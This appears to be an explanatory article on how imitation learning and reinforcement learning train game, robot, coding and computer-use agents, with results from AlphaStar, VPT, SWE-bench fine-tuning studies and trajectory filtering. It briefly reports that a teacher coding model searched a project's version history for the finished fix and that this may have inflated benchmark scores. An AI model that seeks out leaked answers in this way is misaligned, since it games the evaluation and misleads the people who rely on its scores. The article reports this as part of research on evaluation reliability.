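StarCraft II players run an economy and command hundreds of units in real time, without seeing everything the opponent does. A game takes about ten minutes and thousands of actions, and the program AlphaStar has roughly $10^{26}$ possible choices at each step. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained AlphaStar to predict the actions in recorded human games. According to Vice, it learned from 971,000 recordings of players in the top 22%, and then from 16,000 recordings of higher-rated players.

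The researchers entered this agent on the game's public server under an anonymous account, where it played 30 games with each of the three sides a player can choose. Its average rating put it above 84% of ranked human players, towards the lower end of the range of the players it had copied. Any copying errors it made over thousands of actions didn't stop it from winning against most people.

In the game Minecraft, players gather materials and make tools that let them gather better materials. People have posted huge amounts of video of themselves playing, but the videos don't record which keys they pressed, and behaviour cloning needs the actions. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) recovered the actions with an *inverse-dynamics model*, a network that infers each action from the frames before and after it. They trained this network on 1,962 hours of play by contractors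 whose keypresses and mouse movements they had recorded.

Inferring an action afterwards is much easier than predicting it. If the inventory is closed in one frame and open in the next, the player must have pressed the key that opens it. A policy has to predict the keypress from the earlier frames alone, which requires inferring what the player wants to do. On recordings not used in training, the inverse-dynamics model identified 90.6% of keypresses correctly. Later tests suggested that about 100 hours of recordings would have been enough to train it.

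Baker and colleagues used this model to label about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a policy on the labelled video by ordinary behaviour cloning. The policy controls the game with a mouse and keyboard at 20 actions per second, or 72,000 an hour. It learned to chop down trees, cut the logs into planks and build a crafting table, which takes a skilled player about 970 actions. It also learned to swim, hunt animals and climb by stacking blocks under its feet. But it built only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, against 5.44 for the contractors, and it never made any tools.

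Part of this gap may come from the lack of a set goal rather than a lack of skill. The policy had copied players who were doing different things, and it couldn't be told what to make. Baker and colleagues then fine-tuned it, again by cloning, on recordings of contractors who had ten minutes to build a house. Its overall crafting rose 59-fold, and it began to make wooden tools and then stone tools, which take a skilled player about 2,790 actions to make.

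### What reinforcement learning added, and what it needed from imitation

AlphaStar's second stage was a *league*, in which agents trained by RL against a growing collection of one another's past and present versions. Simple self-play in StarCraft can cycle through the same strategies, because A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A. Some agents in the league therefore trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones. After 44 days, the three main agents ranked above 99.8% of ranked human players, compared with about 84% for the agent trained only by imitation. The ranking games were anonymous, so opponents could not study the agents and exploit their habits.

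Every agent in the league had started from imitation, as DeepMind (2019) stated. To find out how much the human data mattered, Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller experiments with one map, one pairing of sides and a limited amount of training. They rated the resulting agents on a scale where an opponent that never acts scores 0:

| Use of human games | Rating (Elo) |
|---|---|
| None, RL from a random start | 149 |
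| Imitation only | 936 |
| RL starting from the imitation agent | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from the imitation agent | 1,400 |
| The same, also steering the agent with strategies from human games | 1,540 |

RL from a random start scored well below the game's own "Very Easy" computer opponent, which scored 418. Vinyals and colleagues explain this with the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft without knowing how to use them, it loses more often, so RL discourages building them. The agent would have to chance upon a sequence of thousands of suitable actions to learn that aircraft are worth having. An agent that has copied people already knows roughly how to build and use them.

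But starting RL from an imitation-trained agent didn't help very much by itself in this test. The resulting agent scored 84 points above pure imitation, enough to win about 62% of games against it. Most of the remaining gain came from keeping the agent close to human play throughout RL. The agent in the first row of the table might also have improved with more training, so the experiment doesn't prove that RL can't learn StarCraft from scratch.

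Baker and colleagues found much the same in Minecraft. They used RL to train agents to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, a task that usually takes skilled players more than twenty. The agent earned a reward for each item along the way, starting with the first log, so it got much more guidance than a coding agent gets from a single test result. Even so, an agent that started from random weights earned almost nothing. To get one log, it has to hold down the attack button for 60 actions in a row. An agent that pressed the button at random half the time would succeed in about one of every billion billion attempts, and the whole training run lasted only about 14 billion frames.

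Starting from the policy cloned on online video, RL learned every stage up to mining iron ore and building a furnace, then got stuck at smelting the iron. Baker and colleagues think the cloned policy was too unlikely to smelt anything, even with the materials in hand. RL can only reinforce what the agent sometimes does. They got past this by first cloning further on videos of the early game and then applying RL. The table compares the resulting agent, which had ten minutes per episode, with human players who had the same goal but played 20-minute episodes:

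| Item obtained | Agent after RL | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% | 57% |
| Diamonds | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

Here too, the agent needed a penalty for drifting from the copied policy. Without it, progress stalled after about 100,000 episodes, and the agent got no further than making crafting tables. While learning through RL to collect wood reliably, it probably lost later skills it had copied but not yet had a chance to use.

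### Robots that practise

Robots can't play millions of games against themselves, and in theory, their continuous movements are hard to learn by imitation. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, November 2025) tested what practice adds on real robots. The model, built at the company Physical Intelligence, turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of two arms, 50 times per second. The robot had 200 seconds to make a double espresso, so a successful run could take up to 10,000 movement commands. The model generates its movements much as a diffusion policy does and plans several at a time. These two techniques limited drift in the simulations of Simchowitz and colleagues.

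Their training method, called RECAP, starts with demonstrations and then repeats three steps. First, the robot attempts the task many times, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. Sometimes a human operator takes over to correct a mistake. Second, a separate network learns to estimate how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for attempts that fail. This estimate, with a minus sign, is the *value* $V$ of a situation. Every step costs one point, so the advantage of what the robot did over the next $N$ steps is

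$$A_t = -N + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t).$$

Suppose the network predicts that 3,000 steps remain, and 50 steps later it predicts 2,800. The advantage is −50 − 2,800 + 3,000, or +150. If the robot instead drops the coffee holder during those 50 steps and the estimate rises to 3,400, the advantage is −450.

In the third step, the robot's policy learns to imitate all of the data, good and bad, but each action comes with a label. Actions whose advantage is above a threshold for the task are labelled "positive", as are all human corrections, and the rest are labelled "negative". When the robot is deployed, the policy is always given the label "positive", so it produces the kind of action that had that label in training. This is still supervised learning on recorded actions, but it isn't myopic in the sense used for behaviour cloning, because the labels depend on what happened later.

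Amin and colleagues compared the model after practice with the same model fine-tuned only on demonstrations of the task. For espresso and for folding varied laundry, practice more than doubled successful completions per hour and cut the failure rate roughly in half. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. Most of the gain in completions must have come from speed, because cutting failures from 20% to 10%, for example, raises successes by only an eighth.

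On the easiest task, folding T-shirts and shorts, the robot already succeeded nearly every time after learning from demonstrations. Two rounds of practice without human corrections still raised its completions per hour by 50%, because a policy that imitates people also copies their pace, while every extra step during practice lowered the reward. In cardboard box assembly, completions per hour fell after the first round of practice, then doubled after the second.

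RL also fixed a recurring error. The researchers laid out a T-shirt in a way that often led the demonstration-trained robot to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no corrections or new demonstrations, the robot folded it correctly 97% of the time.

The baseline robot learned by plain imitation of demonstrations only in its last stage of training. Its earlier, general training had already used the advantage labels. Amin and colleagues found that this combination did better than ordinary fine-tuning without the labels, so a robot trained purely by imitation would presumably have started lower and had more to gain. The company ran these tests on its own robots, and human raters judged the results.

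### Why the later gains differed

In all four domains, imitation produced a policy good enough for RL to start from, and in StarCraft and Minecraft RL got almost nowhere without one. Go was the exception, probably because its rules are so simple to simulate. Even a game between two random players ends with a winner, and a program that knows the exact rules can look ahead to find better moves than its network would produce alone. AlphaStar's self-play games also had winners, but AlphaStar had no such search to improve its moves.

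The gains from training after imitation are hard to compare, because one is measured in amateur ranks, another in percentiles and a third in espressos per hour. They also depend on how well each system already performed after imitation. The T-shirt-folding robot already succeeded almost every time, so further training improved its speed. The gains also depend on how much practice the developers could provide. Each AlphaStar agent trained for 44 days on 32 specialised chips, whereas the robots had hundreds of attempts per round.

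None of these experiments gave imitation as much extra data and computing power as RL received, so RL may have added more to these imitators than it would have added to the best imitator anyone could have trained. In Minecraft, more video was still helping at the largest amount tried, and Baker and colleagues estimated that they could collect over a million hours. Policies trained on less than about 5,000 hours of play didn't build crafting tables before fine-tuning, and stone tools appeared only after training on the full 70,000 hours and then fine-tuning on the house-building recordings.

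## How far does fine-tuning on expert trajectories carry a language-model agent?

The Minecraft agents copied people, but coding agents usually learn from another language model, so developers can get more demonstrations by running that model again. Several groups have fine-tuned the same open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on large numbers of these trajectories. This raised its resolve rate on a standard benchmark (the share of software issues it fixes) from about 6% to about 60% without any RL.

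### From a software issue to a training example

The pipeline starts with tasks whose solutions a program can check. One source is GitHub issues that people have already fixed and written tests for. Restoring the code to just before the fix gives a task. The other source is working code with bugs added on purpose. *SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used both. To create bugs, a language model rewrote a function from its name and description, or a script removed a condition or changed an operator. A model then wrote the issue report. The real fixes changed an average of 138 lines across 3.7 files, while fixes for the artificial bugs changed an average of 19 lines in one file. Artificial bugs take fewer resources to produce, partly because many of them can share one installation of the library, while each real issue needs its own.

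Next, the teacher attempts each task inside a *scaffold*, the program that gives the model its tools, runs its commands and returns the output. Song and colleagues had their two teachers try each issue 3 to 12 times. Tao and colleagues noticed that their teacher sometimes searched the project's version history for the finished fix, so they deleted the later history. The teacher also made avoidable errors, such as requesting lines 345 to 381 of a 380-line file. Once the scaffold corrected such requests automatically, the average attempt fell from 66.6 turns to 62.5.

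The developer then filters the results. Song and colleagues dropped failed attempts, attempts longer than 80,000 tokens or 100 turns, and attempts with unreadable tool calls. They also dropped, as too easy, every issue the teachers solved every time. This left 12,567 of the 52,845 successful trajectories. A student trained on these resolved 57.8% of the benchmark's issues, compared with 54.2% for one trained on a random sample of successful trajectories.

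The trajectories also have to match the format the student will use to call its tools. Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026), a collection of 258,134 coding trajectories, uses the format of Qwen's coding models, which puts tool calls inside XML tags. All of its trajectories come from one scaffold, and Together AI warns that a student trained on them might do worse with other tools or instructions.

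During fine-tuning, the environment's text is excluded from the loss, as usual. Tao and colleagues also masked the teacher's steps that caused errors, so the student reads these steps but doesn't learn to produce them. Song and colleagues used the ordinary mask, extended the model's context window (the amount of text it can read at once) from 32,000 to 80,000 tokens, and went through the data five times. They report about 60,000 training instances, probably counting each of the 12,567 trajectories once per pass.

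Finally, the student works alone on *SWE-bench Verified*, a set of 500 real issues from 12 Python projects. With 500 issues, a score near 60% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so differences of a point or two between models mean little. The 3.6-point gain from filtering out easy issues is not far outside that range.

### One model after four rounds of data collection

Song and colleagues collected the first three scores below from earlier publications, and the fourth is their own. The last comes from Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), who describe their two-stage method in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*. All the models start from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

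| Fine-tuned on | Trajectories | Scaffold | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | OpenHands | 6.2% |
| SWE-Gym | 491 | OpenHands | 20.6% |
| SWE-smith | about 5,000 | SWE-agent | 40.2% |
| SWE-Master, fine-tuning stage | 12,567 | R2E-Gym | 57.8% |
| SWE-ZERO, then SWE-HERO | 300,000, then 13,000 | OpenHands | 62.2% |

The rows differ in more than the number of trajectories. SWE-Gym's tasks came from 11 code repositories, while SWE-Master's came from more than 1,400. The teachers also improved, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet for SWE-smith to newer models for the later groups.

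The scaffold also affects the resolve rate. Song and colleagues list a rate of 74.0% for the model MiniMax-M2.1 in its developer's own scaffold, but measured 68.4% in R2E-Gym. For GLM-4.7, the figures are 73.8% and 66.2%. The scaffold alone could therefore account for a gap of six or eight points between two rows. That is far too little to explain a rise from 6.2% to 57.8%, but more than the difference between the last two rows. For the same reason, it's hard to rank SWE-HERO's 62.2% against the 61.4% that SWE-Master reached after a further stage of RL.

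Some of the early gain probably comes from learning to use the tools at all. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) note that a model that can't reliably produce valid tool calls will fail as a coding agent however well it programs. A model that starts out better has less to gain. Qwen3-32B, a newer model of the same size, resolved 23.2% of the issues before Tao and colleagues fine-tuned it and 52.6% afterwards. They attribute 25.6 points of this gain to the data and the other 3.8 to masking out errors and training on short trajectories before long ones.

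As the data grows, each additional trajectory adds less. Song and colleagues found that the resolve rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data and began to level off after 48,000 instances. The student also went from needing about 115 turns per issue at the start to 94 at the end. Together AI fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 155,144 successful trajectories and reports a resolve rate of 59.4%. It used the same student, teacher and scaffold as *SWE-Lego* but nearly nine times as many trajectories, and scored about seven points higher. Perhaps not all of that gain came from the data, since the two groups also trained in different ways.

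*LIMI* (2025) claims, by contrast, that a few dozen well-chosen demonstrations are enough. The results for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B don't support this for a model that can barely do the task to begin with. It still scored only 20.6% after training on 491 trajectories, and the larger and better collection behind SWE-Master added another 37 points. A few dozen demonstrations might do more for a model already trained extensively as an agent, because they would only need to draw out existing skills. None of the experiments above used so few trajectories, so they test the claim only indirectly.

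### Demonstrations without running the tests

These datasets leave out many projects because nobody can get their old code to install and run automatically. Two groups found ways to use such code anyway.

Ludwig and colleagues forbade their teacher, Qwen3-Coder-480B, to run any code. It could search, read and edit files, but had to submit its fix untested. They threw out the 35% of attempts in which the teacher tried to run code anyway. This first stage, SWE-ZERO, gave them 300,000 trajectories for 150,000 real code changes, and they didn't check whether the fixes worked. In the second stage, SWE-HERO, the student trained on 13,000 trajectories in which the teacher could run code and tests. They kept failed attempts in this set too.

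The student resolved 55.7% of SWE-bench Verified with the second stage alone and 62.2% with both. The first stage helped more on 300 issues in other programming languages, where it raised the result from 30.8% to 44.1%, even though all the training trajectories were in Python. So the student had apparently learned something general about navigating a codebase.

Ludwig and colleagues also tested the models with and without the ability to run code:

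| | Cannot run code | Can run code |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 59.4% | 69.6% |
| Student | 57.7% | 62.2% |

The student nearly matches the teacher at reading code and writing a fix. Most of the gap between them appears when both can run tests and respond to the results. Doing so adds about 10 points to the teacher's score but only 4.5 to the student's. The student may gain less because it was trained on far fewer trajectories of this kind. Responding to results may also be harder to copy, because it depends on what the student's own edits have done.

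*SERA* replaces the tests with a comparison between two attempts. Shen and colleagues choose a function at random and tell the teacher, rather vaguely, that there is a certain type of bug related to it. They use 51 such types, some of them closer to tidying up than to fixing a fault. The teacher changes the code, and this first change, $P_1$, becomes the reference. The teacher then writes a description of the change, in the style of a request on GitHub. In a second attempt, it sees only the description and the original code, and produces a change $P_2$. The score is the share of the first change's lines that reappear in the second:

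$$r = \frac{|P_2 \cap P_1|}{|P_1|}.$$

If the first change has ten lines and the second reproduces six of them, $r$ is 0.6. A developer can keep only the trajectories above some threshold, such as 0.5. A high score means only that the description was clear enough for the teacher to write much the same code again, and the change may still be wrong. Shen and colleagues argue that a trajectory is valuable mainly for the skills it demonstrates, such as interpreting a request and finding the right place in the code, and that it can demonstrate them without a perfect fix.

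Their 32-billion-parameter student resolved 49.5% of SWE-bench Verified with a context window of 32,000 tokens, and 54.2% with 64,000. Changing this one setting at test time raised the score by almost five points, which is another reason not to read much into small gaps between published scores.

### Doubts about the benchmark

All of these scores come from SWE-bench Verified, which people in the field no longer trust very much. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. As The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the auditors examined 138 issues that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 issues (16% of the whole benchmark), had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. The auditors also found that leading models had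 seen some of the problems during training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

An agent may also find the answer in the project's version history, as the teacher in *SWE-Lego* sometimes did. Tao and colleagues blocked this in their evaluation and think it inflated some earlier scores. Hiding the later history made little difference to their teacher, whose success rate on 100 training tasks fell from 31% to 30%. Other models may have relied on it more, and Ludwig and colleagues note that most scores are published without specifying whether the agent could see it.

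The benchmark is also narrow. According to Together AI, 231 of the 500 issues come from a single project, the web framework Django.

Faulty tests lower the best models' scores most, because these tests are concentrated among the issues that models tend to fail. They don't explain why fine-tuning raised a score from 6% to 60%. Earlier exposure to the fixes is harder to rule out, because Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's training before fine-tuning may have included some of them, and learning to use the tools could have let it apply them. The 44.1% score on issues in other programming languages is some evidence that this isn't the main explanation, though those issues are public too. So the large rise is probably real, but the ranking of the top models is uncertain.

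### People demonstrating computer use

Agents that operate desktop software with a mouse and keyboard often learn from people. The largest such dataset with published details is AgentNet, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *OpenCUA*. It contains 22,625 tasks that people carried out on their own computers, in more than 140 applications and 190 websites. The tasks took 18.6 steps on average, as Wang and colleagues asked for more than 15 and rejected tasks with fewer than five.

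A recording of one task can contain thousands of small mouse movements and key presses. Wang and colleagues merged them into actions such as "click at this position" or "type this text", and paired each action with a screenshot from just before it. For clicks, they used a screenshot from before the mouse started moving. Otherwise the pointer would already be on the right button, and the student could learn to click wherever the pointer was.

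Plain behaviour cloning worked badly, even on a larger set of about 27,000 trajectories that included some the group didn't release. The student completed 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, and more data hardly helped. The position of a click gives very little information about why the person clicked there. Wang and colleagues therefore had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write out the reasoning for each step. Given the task, the screenshots and the person's action, it explained what was on the screen, what had happened so far and why this action came next. Another pass checked each step against the screenshots before and after it, and the group left wrong or redundant steps out of training.

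With this reasoning added, their largest student, with 72 billion parameters, completed 45.0% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the model and the mix of training data had also changed, but Wang and colleagues' own tests suggest that the added reasoning accounts for an important part of the gain. The student therefore no longer learns only from people, since it learned its actions from human demonstrations but its reasoning from a model that explained the demonstrators' choices afterwards.

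These human demonstrations are also short. AgentNet's trajectories average less than half as many steps as the successful coding trajectories in Together AI's collection, which average around 50. *CUA-Suite* (2026) offers continuous video of about 10,000 tasks in 87 professional applications, but it totals about 55 hours, or about 20 seconds per task. From such recordings, a student can copy how an expert uses a program's menus, but not how someone keeps track of a project over an afternoon.

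### Trajectories longer than the context window

When a task takes hundreds of steps, the full trajectory may not fit into the model's context window. *KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem on PaperBench, a benchmark in which the agent must reproduce the results of a machine-learning paper. A judge model grades the agent's code against a detailed list of criteria. Claude 4.5 Sonnet supplied the expert trajectories.

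They cut each trajectory into overlapping pieces, and put the task description and the part where the teacher reads the paper at the start of every piece. Suppose a trajectory has 700 steps, and 200 of them fit into the window after this fixed opening. With an overlap of 50 steps, the pieces cover steps 1–200, 151–350, 301–500, 451–650 and 601–700. The loss for an action at step 620 in the last piece is then

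$$-\log \pi_\theta(a_{620} \mid p, h_{601:620}),$$

where $p$ is the fixed opening and $h_{601:620}$ is the history from step 601 up to the point where the teacher chose the action. The overlap gives that action a second, longer history in the fourth piece, which starts at step 451.

The student can't learn to use something it saw at step 300 when it acts at step 620, unless the information is also in a file it can reopen. This limits what imitation can teach here, but the student has the same context window when it works alone, so the limit applies then too.

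Before this training, the student had already been fine-tuned more generally on code, mathematics and search. It scored 38.6 on PaperBench and stopped after 115 turns on average. Afterwards it scored 55.9 and worked for 733 turns, or almost nine hours. (RL then raised the score to 62.6.) The gain comes from both splitting the trajectories and adding thousands of new demonstrations of this kind of task, which Liu and colleagues didn't test separately. Still, next-step imitation was evidently enough to keep the model working productively for more than six times as many turns.

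### How much of a trajectory to copy

Even when a whole trajectory fits, training on all of it may not be best. Dang, Just and Jia tested this in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (October 2026). They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the same 59,407 command-line trajectories four times, cutting them off at a different length each time. Each of the four resulting models then attempted every task in the first version of Terminal-Bench eight times.

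| Training stops after | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Tasks solved at least six times | 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Training time in hours | 10 | 22 | 35 | 51 |

The student trained on the shortest beginnings tended to stop too early. With longer ones, students more often diagnosed a failure and went on to solve the task. Beyond 12,000 tokens, success levelled off and the students began to work longer than necessary. Successful runs grew from 10.8 to 12.7 rounds of interaction.

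Dang and colleagues explain the levelling-off with a bound on how much worse the student imitates whole trajectories than the best available policy would. If training covers the first $H$ steps of $N$ trajectories, it has the form

$$B(H) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{C(H) + \log(2/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\delta$ is again the chance that the guarantee fails. The first term, $B(H)$, is the loss from never having seen the later steps, and it shrinks as $H$ grows. $C(H)$ measures how complex the behaviour is that the student has to learn, and it grows, because trajectories that begin alike become more and more different. Foster and colleagues' guarantee for behaviour cloning didn't depend on the horizon, but only for a fixed set of policies. Here the longer horizon makes the learning problem itself harder. In line with this, the students predicted the teacher's later tokens less well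 than the earlier ones, even in the stretch they had trained on. The bound concerns imitation, not success at the task, and Dang and colleagues say that it doesn't explain why the agents carried on for too long.

They then trained the student on the first 8,000 tokens of every trajectory before continuing to 16,000 tokens on only some of them. They kept the continuations to which the half-trained student assigned the highest probability. Keeping the top three quarters raised the number of successful attempts from 110 to 126. Keeping the top half raised it to 122, with 23% less training time. But keeping the *least* likely half did almost as well, with 120. When half are kept, then, most of the benefit seems to come from training in two stages, which also gives the student extra passes over the early steps, rather than from the choice of trajectories.

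The difference in results between cutoffs of 12,000 and 16,000 tokens is small, and Dang and colleagues' error margins don't include variation between training runs, because they come from repeated tests of one trained model. The best cutoff also depends on the task and the student. The median coding trajectory in Together AI's collection has 38,000 tokens, and Song and colleagues got good results from training on up to 80,000. A 12,000-token cutoff would usually leave out the end of the expert's work on such a task.

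### The distance to stronger agents

On SWE-bench Verified, the best student in the table above resolved 62.2% of the issues. In the same scaffold, Ludwig and colleagues measured 80.2% for MiniMax-M2.5, an open model from February 2026. On PaperBench, *KLong* scored 55.9 after imitation, while its teacher scored 69.8. In computer use, the 72-billion-parameter student of Wang and colleagues did about as well as Claude 4 Sonnet, but both failed on more than half of the tasks. Newer models have replaced the 2025 Claude models in these comparisons, so the gap to the best current agents is probably wider.

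Small students are still weak at long command-line tasks. After its imitation stage, *KLong* solved only 7 of the 48 tasks in Terminal-Bench Hard, although it has 106 billion parameters and had learned to work for hours on research papers. Dang and colleagues' two-stage students succeeded in 73 of 712 attempts (about 10%) on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with eight attempts at each of its 89 tasks.

None of these gaps shows how far imitation itself falls short, because the stronger agents also differ in size and in the rest of their training. Part of the problem is consistency. Together AI's student resolved 59.4% of the issues in a single attempt and 78.6% in at least one of sixteen attempts, so for about a fifth of the benchmark it can produce a working fix but doesn't do so reliably.

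## Does keeping only successful trajectories bring long-horizon reward back in?

Many datasets of agent trajectories contain only attempts that passed a test. Together AI, for example, did not train on any of the failed attempts it collected. The loss for an action at step 1 still depends only on how likely the student is to take that action, but the action is in the training data only if the tests pass some fifty steps later. The result of the whole task therefore affects which first steps the student copies, so the training signal is no longer strictly myopic.

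Developers call this practice rejection sampling, or filtered behaviour cloning. It is a simple form of RL when a model copies its own successful attempts, but it is less closely related to RL when the model copies a teacher's.

### Filtering as a policy gradient

Let $R(\tau)$ be 1 if an attempt passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Failed attempts then add nothing to the policy gradient, the direction in which RL moves the weights. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, what remains is

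$$\nabla_\theta J = p\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta,\;R(\tau)=1}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\right].$$

Here $\log\pi_\theta(\tau)$ is short for the sum of $\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$ over all steps. The expectation covers only successful attempts and is the direction in which behaviour cloning on them would move the weights. The two methods differ only in how far they move the weights. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) made this connection in *STaR* for language models that learn from their own reasoning.

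Filtered cloning matches RL exactly only for the first small update. After that the model has changed, so the stored attempts no longer come from the current version. RL keeps collecting new attempts, while filtered cloning usually makes many updates on the same ones.

RL methods usually give failed attempts a negative weight by subtracting a baseline from the reward, as in the date-parser example. This reduces noise without changing the average direction of the update when the attempts are fresh. It can harm training on stored attempts, because the updates can keep lowering the probability of the failures without limit. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that dropping the failures puts an upper bound on the objective, which makes training stable.

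When the attempts come from a teacher with distribution $\mu$, the direction becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\left[R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mu(\tau)}{\pi_\theta(\tau)}\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\right].$$

Training on only the teacher's successful runs is a policy gradient with a distorted reward. If the teacher produces a successful run ten times as often as the student does, the reward for that run is multiplied by ten, so the student learns partly to succeed and partly to resemble the teacher.

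Even so, Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, describe this kind of training as maximising a lower bound on the RL objective. One way to see this uses the inequality $x \ge 1+\ln x$ with $x=\pi_\theta(\tau)/\mu(\tau)$, which gives

$$J(\pi_\theta) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\left[R(\tau)\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\right] + \text{constant}.$$

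The bound is exact when student and teacher behave identically, and it loosens as they diverge.

### An example with two plans

Suppose a model has two ways of fixing bugs. With plan A it writes a failing test first, and it succeeds 60% of the time. With plan B it edits the code straight away and succeeds 20% of the time. It uses each plan on half of its attempts, so it succeeds 40% of the time overall. The developer keeps the successes, trains the model to copy them perfectly, and repeats the process with new attempts:

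| | Share of plan A | Successes per 100 attempts (A + B) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 30 + 10 | 40% |
| After one round | 75% | 45 + 5 | 50% |
| After two rounds | 90% | 54 + 2 | 56% |

Plan A succeeds three times as often as plan B, so each round of filtering triples the ratio of A to B. The model chooses its plan at step 1, long before the tests run, and nobody scored that choice.

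The gain in success rate from one round equals the variance of the plans' success rates divided by their average. Here that is 0.04/0.4, or 10 percentage points. If both plans succeeded 40% of the time, the filter would discard 60% of the data and the model would learn nothing about which plan to use. More rounds bring the success rate closer to 60% but never above it, because the filter only changes how often the model uses plans it already has. In practice, the filter can also select among the many smaller choices within each plan, so the upper limit is less clear.

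### From expert iteration to coding agents

AlphaGo Zero learned by imitating an improved version of itself, since its network copied the moves that its own search preferred. Expert Iteration, a method from 2017, follows the same pattern. A fast "apprentice" imitates a slower, stronger expert, and the improved apprentice becomes the basis for the next expert. Zelikman and colleagues were inspired by Expert Iteration, but replaced the expert's feedback with a check of the final answer.

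The researchers had GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, write out its reasoning for each question after seeing ten worked examples. They kept the reasoning that led to a correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and used the new model for the next round. The model reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, which is 35.9 points higher than a model that only saw worked examples and about the same as a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

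The process stalls when the model stops solving new problems, because it has no correct solutions to imitate for problems it always fails. Zelikman and colleagues therefore showed the model the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint from the training example. This goes beyond the policy gradient, since the model would rarely have produced that reasoning without the hint.

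*RL-STaR* (2024) proves that a suitable starting model improves over repeated rounds and approaches the best possible policy, even if some of its correct answers come from faulty reasoning. The proof leaves out many complications of real training.

For coding agents, self-filtering has worked less well than this theory suggests. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, found that it worked in a scaffold that leads the model through fixed stages, where the model reached 19.7% on an easier set of 300 issues. They found it ineffective in a scaffold that lets the model choose its own steps. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, report that a 32-billion-parameter student became much worse after training on its own successes. This may be partly because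 these students took many training steps on a limited set of stored attempts, and self-filtering no longer matches RL under those conditions.

### How much difference the filter makes

Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, tested the filter directly. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on trajectories from *SWE-smith* (2025), using equal numbers of successful and failed attempts, and ran each model seven times or more on SWE-bench Verified:

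| Training data | Resolve rate |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failed attempts | 28.5% |
| 5,000 failed and 5,000 successful | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successful attempts | 30.9% |
| Both, without copying harmful steps from the failures | 32.2% |

The student gained 23.9 points from copying successful trajectories and 21.5 from copying only failed ones, so the filter accounts for 2.4 points, or about a tenth of the gain. When Slinko and colleagues read 20 trajectories, they judged that at most 24% of the steps in failed runs were mistakes. The rest are ordinary searches, file readings and edits that a weak student can learn from. A pass-or-fail result also carries at most one bit of information, while an attempt contains thousands of tokens that the teacher chose.

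For the last row of the table, a language model marked the harmful steps without knowing whether the attempt had passed. It found only 28% of the harmful steps that people had marked in a sample. Also excluding the steps it marked in successful attempts lowered the result to 29.4%, which is hard to explain if the labels were good. Other groups would need to repeat the 32.2% result before anyone relies on it.

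Shen and colleagues found no significant difference among four levels of verification, with up to 7,400 trajectories. The strictest level kept only attempts that reproduced every line of the teacher's earlier change, and the loosest kept everything. However, the p-value was 0.066 with about three training runs per level, and they warn that three runs can't reliably detect differences below two or three points. They could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Slinko and colleagues measured. Overlap with the teacher's change is also a weaker check than passing tests.

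Other properties of the data mattered much more in the same experiments. When Shen and colleagues removed the teacher's written reasoning and kept only its tool calls, the student's resolve rate fell from 41% to 23%.

They expect that verification may become necessary once a student has learned what unverified trajectories can teach. *Dockerless* (2026) supports this with a student that already resolved nearly 60% of the issues and improved only when trained on selected trajectories. It resolved 58.8% after training on 16,000 unfiltered trajectories, 58.2% after training on a random 4,000 of them, and 60.6% after training on the 4,000 that a verifier model ranked highest. On issues in several programming languages, the gap between the selected and the random trajectories was larger, at 47.7% against 44.3%.

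Passing the tests doesn't guarantee that a trajectory is worth copying, because an outcome filter gives every step of a successful run the same credit, including steps that nearly made it fail. Lauffer and colleagues trained on passing attempts that a student began and an expert finished. Some contained long loops, such as 20 or more file-reading commands in a row. These made up only 3.6% of the data for the 32-billion-parameter student, but leaving them in lowered its resolve rate from 40.0% to 36.4%. For the 7-billion-parameter student they made up 8.5%, and leaving them in lowered its score on the easier set of issues from 17% to 11%.

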